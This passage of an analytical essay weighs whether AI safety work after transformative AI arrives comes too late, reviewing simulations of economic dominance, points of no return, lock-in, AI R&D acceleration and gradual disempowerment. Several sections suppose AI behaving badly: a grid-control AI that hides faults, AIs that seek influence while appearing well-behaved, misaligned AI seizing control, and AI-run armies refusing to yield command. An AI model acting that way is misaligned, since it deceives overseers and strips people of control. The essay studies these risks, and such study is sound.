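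Nobody knows the true values of these constants, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The runs varied in how long the initial advantage lasted and in how quickly investment responded to differences in productivity. Each run covered 20 years, and Sytsma recorded whether the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. To reach that ratio, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

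| Length of initial advantage | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, fast investment | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

Across all the runs, 51% reached a hundredfold gap, and in 21% the follower was on course to catch up. In the other 28%, the constants implied that the gap would keep growing, but after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's. A lead can therefore keep growing and still be small enough for other countries to live with for decades.

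Even with an initial advantage of only three months, more than a third of the runs reached a hundredfold gap. With mid-range values, that advantage would put the leader roughly 13% ahead in quality, use and hardware before any feedback. Of all the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% included an intelligence explosion. Eighty of the other 82 depended on reinvestment in hardware, and two on the loop between use and improvement. Sytsma's summary of the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to that gap of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one.

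### Why these shares are not probabilities

The 51% figure depends on the range Sytsma chose for a, so it is not an estimate of the chance of economic dominance. The model produces an intelligence explosion when a is positive, and Sytsma drew a evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50. About 62% of that range is positive, so about 62% of the runs had an explosion. If the range had ended at 0.10, only a quarter of the runs would have had one. Even if those runs had reached a hundredfold gap as often as before, the overall share would have fallen from 51% to about 24%. Sytsma describes the results as a map of what could happen under different assumptions and says explicitly that they are not forecasts.

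Drawing each constant independently also allows combinations of values that might never occur in reality. Because the constants stay the same throughout a run, the follower doesn't try harder to copy as it falls further behind. Sytsma notes that if it did, some gaps that now grow without limit would level off, though perhaps at a very large size.

The most important omission from Sytsma's model for the early lock-in objection is alignment failure. Sytsma assumes that both sides can deploy AGI reliably and control it, but a leader that hurried to stay ahead might lose control of its AI, which might then gain the advantage instead. The model also covers only income and leaves out armies, alliances and nuclear weapons. Sytsma therefore distinguishes a decisive *economic* advantage from Bostrom's strategic one, and does not claim that even the economic kind would be permanent.

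### Whether the follower can still act

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do after falling behind. Sytsma took each run that had reached a hundredfold gap, went back to when the leader's income first reached five times the follower's, and introduced one of two policies. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and slows its construction of new hardware. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower limits the use of the leader's AI in other countries, for example through technical standards and procurement rules. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years.

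| Policy | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

If there was an intelligence explosion, the follower had little chance once the gap was fivefold. In runs where strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed that gap by only 1.3 years on average. Acting earlier raised strong denial's success rate, but only to about 25%.

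These rates are low partly because Sytsma assumed the policies would have small effects. Strong denial reduces a by 0.06. If a were spread evenly between 0 and 0.50, that would be enough to end the intelligence explosion in 12% of cases, close to the 11.5% in the table. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the runs that reached a hundredfold gap probably had above-average values of a. But a policy that slowed the leader's research more would presumably have worked more often.

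The other success rates may be too high. The country that is behind might be unable to carry out full-stack denial, the policy with the 92.8% success rate, because it requires restricting the leader's supply of computing hardware. At present the United States restricts China's supply, and it is unclear how China could do the same in return.

Sytsma concludes that the timing of an intervention may matter more than its strength. The results support this most strongly when there is an intelligence explosion. Without one, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, while weaker denial lost more of its effect if it began late. A follower that could act forcefully might therefore be able to wait for better evidence.

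The model begins with AI that can do any human job, so even the earliest of these policies counts as work after arrival. The results give some support to the weak objection, because acting sooner usually achieves more. They count against the strong objection in worlds without an intelligence explosion, where a follower could sometimes prevent dominance years after AGI came into use. In worlds with an intelligence explosion, most of the tested policies failed, but none involved alignment research, military deterrence or negotiations with the leader.

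### Gaps in models and gaps in hardware

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which appeared to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost, despite American export controls. But as Sytsma points out in the summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, more efficient models do not necessarily close a country's gap in hardware or in the use of AI.

Suppose a follower's best models were three months behind the leader's. That is just under the low end of Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3 years. But a lead of 0.3 years would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage only if progress were 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. His correction also implies that the lead would shrink if everyone sped up. If progress became ten times faster and the leader's lead in ideas did not grow, three months would shrink to about nine days.

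A hardware gap might be harder to close. Suppose the leader had 16 times the follower's computing capacity, a difference of four doublings. According to an estimate Sytsma cites, better software has recently had about the same effect as doubling computing power every six months. At that rate, the follower would need about two years of software progress to make up the difference, and the leader's software would be improving too.

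In Sytsma's model, a leader could still pull away by reinvesting its income in hardware, even when its rival had nearly caught up in AI quality. Without an intelligence explosion, however, a hundredfold gap usually took well over a decade to develop, so other countries would have years to respond after transformative AI arrived.

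## Whether the outcome is fixed before, at or after arrival

Extra years after transformative AI arrives help only if people can still use them to change the outcome. If the *Timing* premise is true, they can't, because the power to lock in the future comes too soon. The premise is false if the decisive events come much later than arrival, and the objection has a different problem if they come before it.

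### The point of no return

Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, defines the point of no return as the day we lose most of our ability to reduce AI risk. He expects our influence to decline over a period rather than in one day. The point of no return might come when someone deploys a dangerous AI, when its training ends, or years before that, if weaker systems have already changed the course of events for the worse.

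A point of no return need not lock in the outcome. If several misaligned AIs were fighting over the world, humans might have no say in the outcome even though nobody could predict the winner. People who have lost most of their influence also still have some left. If they have lost nine tenths of it, they have good reason to think that earlier work was worth more, which is the weak objection. The strong objection requires them to have lost all of it.

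Kokotajlo argues against using economic growth to date the arrival of transformative AI. Growth speeds up some time after AI acquires the skills that businesses need. The point of no return also results from AI acquiring certain skills, after some delay, but Kokotajlo sees no reason to expect the two sets of skills, or the two delays, to match. The point of no return could therefore come years before or after growth speeds up.

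Lock-in could come before transformative AI arrives if AI became good at politics before it became cheap. An AI that cost $1 million a day to run could not replace ordinary workers, but it could direct a political faction. Faster economic growth also needs new products, robots and factories, which might take years to build. Seizing power can be quicker, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

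A misaligned AI produced by a faulty safety method might not need to take over a government. It could back the respected people who already said the method worked, until nobody listened to the critics. A company or government that dismissed AI risk could win the same argument with much weaker systems. In a cold war between superpowers, the best AI might never go on sale, so military power could shift while economic growth stayed normal. Persuasion tools could also damage public reasoning so badly that people could no longer agree on safety measures.

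Kokotajlo calls these scenarios a brainstorm and his arguments inconclusive. Some of the damage might also be reversible. Ignored critics could regain influence after a serious accident, and Kokotajlo lists such "warning shots" among the things that matter most before the point of no return. The critics are also harder to ignore than when he described them as a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" who write blog posts. In 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly backed calls for greater caution (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek).

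### European conquest before industrial growth

Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. In the year 1000, nobody could have said whether Western culture, Eastern culture or neither would come to dominate the world. By 1700, Kokotajlo thinks, the answer was fairly clear and other peoples could do little to change it. European states then directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, dominated the oceans, and had ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. Yet world economic growth did not really pick up until around 1850.

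The dates support Kokotajlo's claim that conquest can come before growth, but they are weaker evidence that the outcome could no longer be changed by 1700. Britain conquered most of India after 1757, and European states took most of Africa's interior after 1880, when they had steamships and machine guns. Nearly all the colonies later became independent, though some effects lasted, including the spread of European languages and the destruction of many societies in the Americas. Kokotajlo's more cautious wording, that changing the outcome would have been "a lot harder" in 1700 than in 1000 or 1500, describes entrenchment rather than a fixed outcome.

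The conquests he has in mind also took about two centuries. If AI resembles that period but runs 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent would take 2 to 20 years, and people could do a lot of work in 20 years.

Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy, partly because it has no obvious counterpart to alignment failure. He also suggests another version, in which computers and the internet correspond to the sailing ships and AI to the steam engine, so that the technology companies' conquests are already under way. If the same history can place the present either before or after the decisive events, it can't be used to work out when the deadline is.

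### If the deadline comes before arrival

A point of no return before arrival would make work after arrival too late, as the strong objection claims, but it would also make some work before arrival too late. If the point came three years before arrival, a research programme that produced its results one year before arrival would come two years too late.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the point of no return comes three years before arrival, a 30% chance that it comes at arrival and a 50% chance that it comes five years after. A project that finishes four years before arrival is certain to be in time, one that finishes a year before has an 80% chance, and one that finishes two years after has a 50% chance. A funder who treated arrival as the deadline would overvalue the second project and give the third no value.

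Whether the outcome is fixed before arrival depends partly on what counts as arrival. An AI that took over a major government would change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so its arrival would be transformative even if the economy still grew by 3% a year. In that scenario, the point of no return would come before economic growth sped up, but not before transformative AI arrived. Weaker AI could sideline critics and degrade public reasoning clearly before arrival, but people would have the best chance of repairing these kinds of damage because humans would still run the institutions.

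MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* suggests that, because of lock-in escape velocity, even the founders of the United States might turn out to have shaped the distant future. This could happen if their country wins the race to superintelligence and then builds AGI-enforced institutions on the liberal ideas in its Constitution. But the founders' success would still depend on who won that race and what the winners chose to build, so an early decision can have permanent effects and still leave later people with decisions to make.

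### Why it might come soon after arrival

MacAskill expects AGI to drive an explosion of technology, so that within years or decades society would develop many of the inventions that make lock-in possible. How much time this leaves depends on whether everything speeds up together. A simple formula is

T = R/k + S

The time from arrival to lock-in is T = R/k + S, where R is the research that remains, in years at today's pace, k is how many times faster AI makes it, and S is the time needed for things AI cannot speed up, such as some construction, testing and negotiation. If R is 50 years and S is 5, T is 10 years with a tenfold speed-up and five and a half with a hundredfold one. Anyone who expects lock-in within months therefore has to argue both that research will be very fast and that S is very small.

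Rulers would have a reason to seek control early. An intelligence explosion might produce new weapons and extremely persuasive new ideologies, and the surveillance that protected the public from these could also protect the government from its opponents. MacAskill adds that rulers would have superintelligent advisers to tell them that they could pursue their ideology or self-interest for as long as they wanted, and exactly how to do it. This makes an early attempt at *temporary* control likely, but making that control permanent would take more.

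### What would still have to happen

People who wanted to lock in a particular future would first need AIs they could trust to enforce it. Alignment research and the tests needed to show that it had worked could take longer than they hoped. Nobody should postpone the research, but a government could postpone relying on it, for example by refusing to give AIs command of weapons until they had behaved well for years. A ruler who skipped the tests might lose control to the AIs. Difficulty with alignment therefore delays lock-in by humans, but it does not delay a takeover by misaligned AI and may make one more likely.

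Rulers would also need robots to replace the soldiers and police who might disobey them. Someone would have to design and test these robots and build the factories. Going from 10,000 robots to 10 million takes ten doublings. Davidson estimates that physical capital would double every year soon after AGI, and at that rate the increase would take ten years. If the stock doubled every month, it would take only ten months. Legislatures could refuse to pay for the robots or could keep humans in part of the force, but competition makes this restraint harder. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.

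Foreign rivals could delay lock-in further, especially if they had nuclear weapons or comparable AI. It is uncertain how large a lead the leading country would need to overcome them, and it could also choose not to use that lead. Rivals might instead sign an AGI-enforced treaty of the kind MacAskill describes. Researchers would first have to understand an AGI's internal workings well enough for each country to check the other's AIs. Both governments could also give the treaty an end date, and MacAskill thinks some such treaties would be desirable without being permanent.

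Settling space might be quick once the technology existed. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would probably take only as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base. The delay would come from inventing such craft and capturing enough energy to launch them.

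Governments could agree to wait, but they would have to stop every launch, because it would be very hard to catch a craft travelling at nearly the speed of light. They could also use the delay to decide who should get what. If territory went to whoever arrived first, the groups with the most power at the time would keep it, and an auction would favour the richest. A more principled rule could still be a bad one. Some decisions could be made even after a launch, because the craft MacAskill describes would build radio telescopes to receive further instructions. Their owners could claim a distant star long before deciding what to do with it.

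These steps make it unlikely that humans could settle the whole outcome at arrival. The steps could still happen within a few years if AI speeds up building, and persuades governments to act, as quickly as it speeds up research.

### How fast AI research is accelerating

Research has already begun to speed up. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

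Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a confidence interval for the acceleration of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so readers cannot check the reasoning about bottlenecks.

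A doubling may sound modest, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it implies a much larger speed-up for researchers. Better algorithms are only one source of better AI. The other is more computing power for training, and its growth has not sped up in the same way. For overall progress to double, Cotra estimates, algorithms would have to improve roughly two to three times as fast. In a simple model,

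rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments stays the same, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra roughly guesses that researchers now get a tenfold speed-up. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. Cotra writes that if the acceleration causes further acceleration, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

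In the same model, researchers who get ten times as much done produce only about twice the overall progress, because their experiments and training runs still need computing power. As a rough estimate from the model, ten times the labour with unchanged computing power for experiments would make safety research √10, or about 3.2, times as fast, so one year would contain about three years' worth at the old pace. This assumes that AI helps as much with safety as with capabilities. It may not, because much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and many alignment questions don't have them.

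Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, said in an amended filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that progress meets the threshold if one year brings as much improvement as two years would have at the earlier baseline, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the change. The company can either observe this pace or expect it, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to being able to replace all its research staff.

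It can be hard to tell when a company crosses such a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic had done so by 15 July, although Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that it has previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. Benchmarks measure models only after the research behind them has finished. People might therefore pass a point of no return without knowing it, or wrongly believe they had passed one and give up.

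Under Anthropic's policy, safety work continues after the threshold. The company's plans for that stage include recording critical AI development, looking for suspicious behaviour by staff and AIs, and testing alignment systematically. Carrying them out well matters more after the threshold than before it, because faster research leaves less time to correct a mistake.

### Handing decisions to AI

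Even very fast research would not determine how much authority people gave to its products. In November 2026, AI executives argued about this in public. Mills reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters say that once the evidence shows AI drives more safely than people, people should drive far less, and they think the same reasoning will apply to curing diseases and preventing disasters. Mills also quoted Amodei's remark from February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over".

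Other executives objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be comfortable with handing society over to AI. Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future, though neither he nor Wang named Anthropic.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said critics had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He wrote that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and that its deployment might need to slow or stop in some cases, including when AI helps build its successors without adequate human supervision. Axios stood by its report. Castro notes that the executives may disagree less in practice than in their rhetoric, since Altman and Amodei both say that people should stay in control and both run companies that automate increasingly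 complex work.

The important question for the *Timing* premise is whether people can reverse a decision. A city that disliked its self-driving cars could return to human drivers, but a government that put AIs in charge of its army might find that they refused to give up command. Amodei's distinction is roughly the same, but many separate tasks could add up to something like government. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People might then still have the legal right to overrule AI but not know enough to use it.

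Software development may be an early test of when handing work to AI becomes irreversible. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). Engineers can take that work back as long as they still understand the code. If they lose that understanding, the handover could become irreversible without anyone choosing that.

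Even the employees Mills describes expect people to hand over authority, so people could also wait. The date of a permanent handover would then depend partly on what voters, governments and companies did after arrival, and defenders of the *Timing* premise cannot take that date for granted. If people waited, some might die in accidents that AI would have prevented, and a country that waited might fall behind one that did not. A hospital could avoid many of those deaths by letting AI choose treatments while its doctors kept the skill and authority to overrule it. A similar safeguard would be much harder to keep over an army made up entirely of AIs.

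## Worlds with several powers or gradual change

The quickest routes to lock-in end with a single winner. The world might instead be multipolar, with several parties holding advanced AI and none dominating the rest. In some multipolar worlds, but not all, the future would stay open because no party could settle it alone.

Safety work after transformative AI arrives would have very different prospects in three possible worlds with rival powers. In the first, the rivals keep making mistakes that people notice and correct, so the outcome is open and can be steered. In the second, competition pushes all the rivals towards a result that none of them chose, so the outcome is open but nobody is steering it. In the third, the rivals reach a balance stable enough to last for ages, which locks in a good deal even though nobody has won.

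### Why several powers might last

Many governments fear depending on foreign technology. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, Bego (2026) argues that this fear could produce a multipolar AI market, although the United States and China still dominate. Bego cites reports that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to email after American sanctions in 2025. Japan now subsidises domestic cloud services, while smaller countries are hedging between American and Chinese products or adopting cheap open-source models. Military spending also helps local firms. Ukraine's drone experts have become good enough that the US military has called on them for help against Iranian drones.

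A fall in the stock market could help smaller countries too. Large American companies spent more than $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in 2025, and investors are becoming sceptical that the spending will pay off. If investors withdrew their money, companies might compete less to build the best model and more to find uses for models that are good enough. Smaller countries are better placed for that kind of competition.

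Bego leaves AGI out of the analysis and assumes fairly steady technical progress, so the paper gives reasons to expect several suppliers of AI *before* transformative AI arrives but cannot show that they would keep up afterwards. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal doubts that they would, and thinks the middle powers will never catch up if advanced models can rapidly improve AI itself.

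Segal also treats the leading AI companies as powers in their own right. They understand the technology better than their regulators, and they could cut a weaker state off from their models during a tax dispute. So even a world with one dominant country might have several centres of power, at least until its government took control of the companies.

Rivalry also doesn't guarantee that corrections last. In 2018, employees of Alphabet, Google's parent company, walked out over its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to speed up the military's adoption of AI, and the company limited its involvement. By 2026, Bego reports, several large American technology companies were taking part openly. People could still reverse the first decision eight years later, whether the mistake was that decision or its reversal.

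### AI as a normal technology

In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason to expect time for correction. They accept that AI may matter as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but they expect its effects to take decades. Researchers first have to improve the methods, companies have to turn them into products, and some people have to start using them. Organisations and laws then have to adapt, which is the slowest stage.

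Their model is the electrification of factories. Owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators without changing anything else, which did not work. It took 40 years to learn to rearrange the whole factory around power that could go wherever workers needed it.

Worries about safety slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One tool for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. They think risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, so every hospital, regulator and employer gets a chance to refuse it or demand changes. They would rather make society resilient than take drastic measures against superintelligence, because they think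 such measures would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

If they are right, the *Timing* premise is false. Arrival would last for decades, and people could correct mistakes throughout.

In its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, argues that the boldest adopters set the pace of adoption and the most cautious hardly matter. Hospitals may reject a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. When Grok, X's chatbot, began calling itself "MechaHitler", its owners withdrew it only briefly, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. The group expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most, none of which has to wait for a medical regulator.

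Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence for gradual change comes from medicine and criminal justice, but an army could adopt AI in three years even if hospitals take 30. Their argument is therefore stronger for most people's daily lives than for the distribution of power, which matters more for lock-in.

### What 2026 has shown

In a July conference speech, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example because AI starts to improve itself. Narayanan also made claims that later events could test, including that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" in which scientists connect apparently unrelated ideas.

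Four months later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than a century and a half (Kanjilal, 2026, *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*). Yudkowsky remarked that only a week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035 (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). After this, it is hard to argue that AI is nowhere near making great discoveries.

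Narayanan's related claim that AI improves fastest at tasks whose results someone can check held up better. Volunteers verified the proof by computer, but nobody can check a constitution or a treaty that way. This is only partly reassuring, because Yudkowsky expects the same methods to work for anything people can definitely test, including improving AI's ability to build AI.

Narayanan also argued that AI was speeding up only the writing and debugging of software, about a third of a software engineer's work, and not deciding what to build or taking responsibility for the result. Even if that third took no time, engineers would work at most 1.5 times as fast. The twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report would require AI to have removed eleven twelfths of the work. Even if they are exaggerating and the true figure is threefold, AI must have removed two thirds. So either their impression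 is badly wrong or AI is now speeding up parts of the job that Narayanan thought it would not.

Evidence from outside the AI companies better supports Narayanan's view. His team measured the reliability of AI agents, including whether they succeed every time at the same task and whether they can detect their own failures. Over about two years, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Companies that rushed to automate their business processes have incurred costs and legal liability. On this evidence, people may have decades to correct how schools and hospitals use AI, but much less time to correct what happens inside the AI companies.

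People also need some idea of what their corrections will do. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) notes that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts were eerily accurate about the technology but much less accurate about its social effects. Most observers did not foresee that flattering chatbots would harm some users, while several widely predicted dangers, such as AI manipulating elections, had not materialised. This favours later work, because people who wait can respond to the problems that actually occur.

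### A world where correction works

Suppose that five years after transformative AI arrives, four blocs have comparable AI and each uses it to run its electricity grid. Engineers in one bloc trained their system to report a stable supply, and it learned to hide faults. The faults accumulate until millions of people lose power for three days.

An auditor could compare the system's reports with readings from the power stations, find the deception and check whether the other three systems do the same. A treaty negotiator could use the scare to get all four governments to report such failures and admit inspectors. An alignment researcher could work out how the training rewarded concealment, then publish a better method. All of this work depends on a failure that nobody had seen before transformative AI arrived.

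It also depends on the blocs using different systems. If each system has an independent 10% chance of failing like this within ten years, there is a 34% chance that at least one of the four will fail, which would warn the others, and only a 1 in 10,000 chance that all four will. But if all four grids run on copies of one model, there could be a 10% chance that they all fail together. The shift to cheap open-source models that Bego describes could therefore increase the number of powers without making the world much better at catching mistakes.

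### How people could lose influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a world in which humans lose power without anyone seizing it. People control large institutions partly through explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because institutions need them. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and military service has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate, even if its leaders don't care about them.

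AI could remove this dependence one decision at a time. A company replaces its workers because AI is cheaper, and its rivals have to follow. The government then gets more of its revenue from AI companies and less from wage earners, much as an oil-rich state can live on its oil, so it has less reason to listen to the public. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, which shapes what they ask of companies and governments. Each of these changes makes the others easier, and they could all happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

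People might not object at first, because they could become much richer while their share of influence shrank. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this relative loss from an absolute one, in which people can no longer secure even what they need to live. By the time the loss became absolute, people might no longer have the means to reverse it.

The obvious remedies can shift the burden from one institution to another. For example, if the state taxes AI to support people who have lost their wages, those people depend more on the state just as it needs them less. Kulveit and colleagues believe the result could be permanent and could even lead to extinction.

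Christiano told a similar story, which he called "going out with a whimper", six years earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019). Its premise is that some goals are much easier to measure than others. Trial and error can teach an AI to reduce *reported* crimes, but preventing crime is harder to measure. Automated police might therefore end up hiding their failures and discouraging complaints. Investors would still own companies on paper, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking their money had done some good. People would fix such problems for a while, until the system became too complicated for them to understand.

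Christiano described what might happen if people fail to make AI do what they intend. Kulveit and colleagues think that succeeding at this would not be enough, because the pressure comes from competition between the companies and states that give the AI its goals.

Christiano described a second danger that can follow the first. Some AI systems might learn to seek influence, and behave well only while that was the best way to get it. A war or a cyberattack might then set off many failures at once, from which humans could not recover. He warned that people who are good at fixing small failures may never see a medium-sized one that would alert them to the danger. The four blocs with their electricity grids would therefore be wrong to treat a long run of successful repairs as proof of safety.

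### Whether people would let it happen

Davidson makes the main criticism of the gradual disempowerment argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he calls very rough notes. He thinks the convincing versions of the argument either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding all the power.

On the economy, he argues that if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, governments could take more than half in tax. On culture, he points out that humans with money would still decide what sells. He finds it hard to see how the heads of the leading governments and AI companies could lose their power without noticing, since aligned AI advisers would tell them what was happening. There are only a few dozen such people, so they should be able to agree on a way to stop it. He guesses that, if people solve alignment,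 the disempowerment of *all* humans is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

*Also very rough response*, a comment on the post, replies that some convincing versions need neither egregiously misaligned AI nor a human elite. It doubts, for instance, that ordinary people could protect themselves by owning a slice of the whole economy. Davidson's proposed tax also depends on the state still wanting to collect it for the public's benefit, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

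Another proposal is to give everyone a loyal AI that represents their interests. Kulveit and colleagues recommend this, but one of them argues in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerment* that it is not a complete solution. Purely economic remedies don't address where people's preferences come from. If people had learned from a culture shaped by AI to want less control, their loyal representatives would help them give it up.

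Davidson also constructs the best version of the view he is criticising. He imagines a world with about 20 leading AI companies and several geopolitical blocs, where anyone who uses slightly misaligned AI gains a big competitive advantage. People adopt ideologies that excuse using it, saying that they don't care what happens in 20 years, or that making the paperclips an AI wants is as good a use of resources as any. Truthful AI is available, but most people prefer AI that plays down the risks. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected. It requires many competitors, so having several powers makes the problem worse.

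Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. They show societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas real people organise, strike and vote for politicians who promise to stop the slide. Such resistance could make the path branch or reverse. Christiano had already allowed for popular movements, but expected most to be badly directed and countries that slowed down to fall behind. Jedlička gives good reason to think the drift is not inevitable, but opposition could make the future less predictable without making it easier to steer.

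Jedlička also stresses that expectations can change events. If enough customers believe a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. The early lock-in objection could work the same way, since a government convinced that the first few months will settle everything has a strong reason to rush.

Davidson suggests leaving much of the work on this danger until it has begun, which is the opposite of what even the weak objection recommends. He reasons that because the danger would unfold slowly, people could understand it better by then, and they would have powerful AI to help. His advice is sound if people can see the decline as it happens, but in Christiano's story they can't, because the figures they rely on keep looking good.

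### What later workers could change in a drifting world

Suppose that two groups of countries each produce half of the world's output soon after transformative AI arrives. In one group, humans review every important decision that AI makes. This slows the group's growth to 20% a year, while the other group grows at 30%. No one attacks anyone, but within nine years the careful group produces only a third of world output, and within 28 years less than a tenth. Its leaders would probably abandon the reviews long before that. They could argue, as *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) does about America's defences, that a country must not slow down while its adversaries speed up.

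An alignment researcher could help by reducing how much review slows growth. If better tools cut the slowdown from ten percentage points to one, the careful group would take about 90 years, instead of nine, to fall to a third of world output. That might be long enough for other countries to see the advantages of being careful. The researcher could also build AI that helps people work out what is true, which Christiano contrasts with AI that merely persuades them.

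A treaty negotiator could try to get both groups to require reviews, so that neither loses ground to the other. The faster group would want something in return, such as access to the careful group's markets, and it would get a better deal early on, while those markets were still large. Each group would also have to believe that the other was carrying out the reviews.

An auditor could detect a gradual loss of human influence, but would need to look beyond official reports. For example, an official who approves 10,000 AI decisions a day and never changes one is not really reviewing them. An auditor could measure how often people overrule AI and what happens when they do, or how much of a government's revenue still comes from taxes on its citizens' wages. Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking human influence in roughly this way. These measurements would not stop the decline, but without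 them voters might not notice it.

These people could change a lot in the first decade but much less in the third. The drifting world therefore supports the weak objection if people respond late, but it gives no reason to think that safety work must be done before transformative AI arrives.

### How a balance of power could become permanent

Several powers might also stop drifting and stay where they are. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes a condition called defence dominance, in which holding territory is much easier than taking it. Suppose an attacker needs more than r times the defender's resources to win. A power with a share s of the world's resources is then safe from all the others combined if

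1 − s < r × s, or s > 1/(1 + r)

If attack and defence are equally easy, r is 1 and only a power with more than half of everything is safe. If r is 10, any power with more than about 9% is safe, so up to ten powers could be safe at once. Borders would then no longer change by conquest, even if the powers were hostile to one another.

Defence has been easier than attack before, in the age of castles and in the trenches of the First World War, but new weapons always ended its advantage. MacAskill argues that if defence were still easier once people had invented every important technology, nothing would reverse that advantage. Nobody knows whether defence would be easier at that point. The figure of 10 is only an example.

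If star systems are as easy to defend as MacAskill suspects, their first division would have lasting effects even if no one conquered the world. The owners might later trade some systems or give them away, but what each party ended up with would still depend heavily on what it had to trade, and a group that started with nothing would have little to offer.

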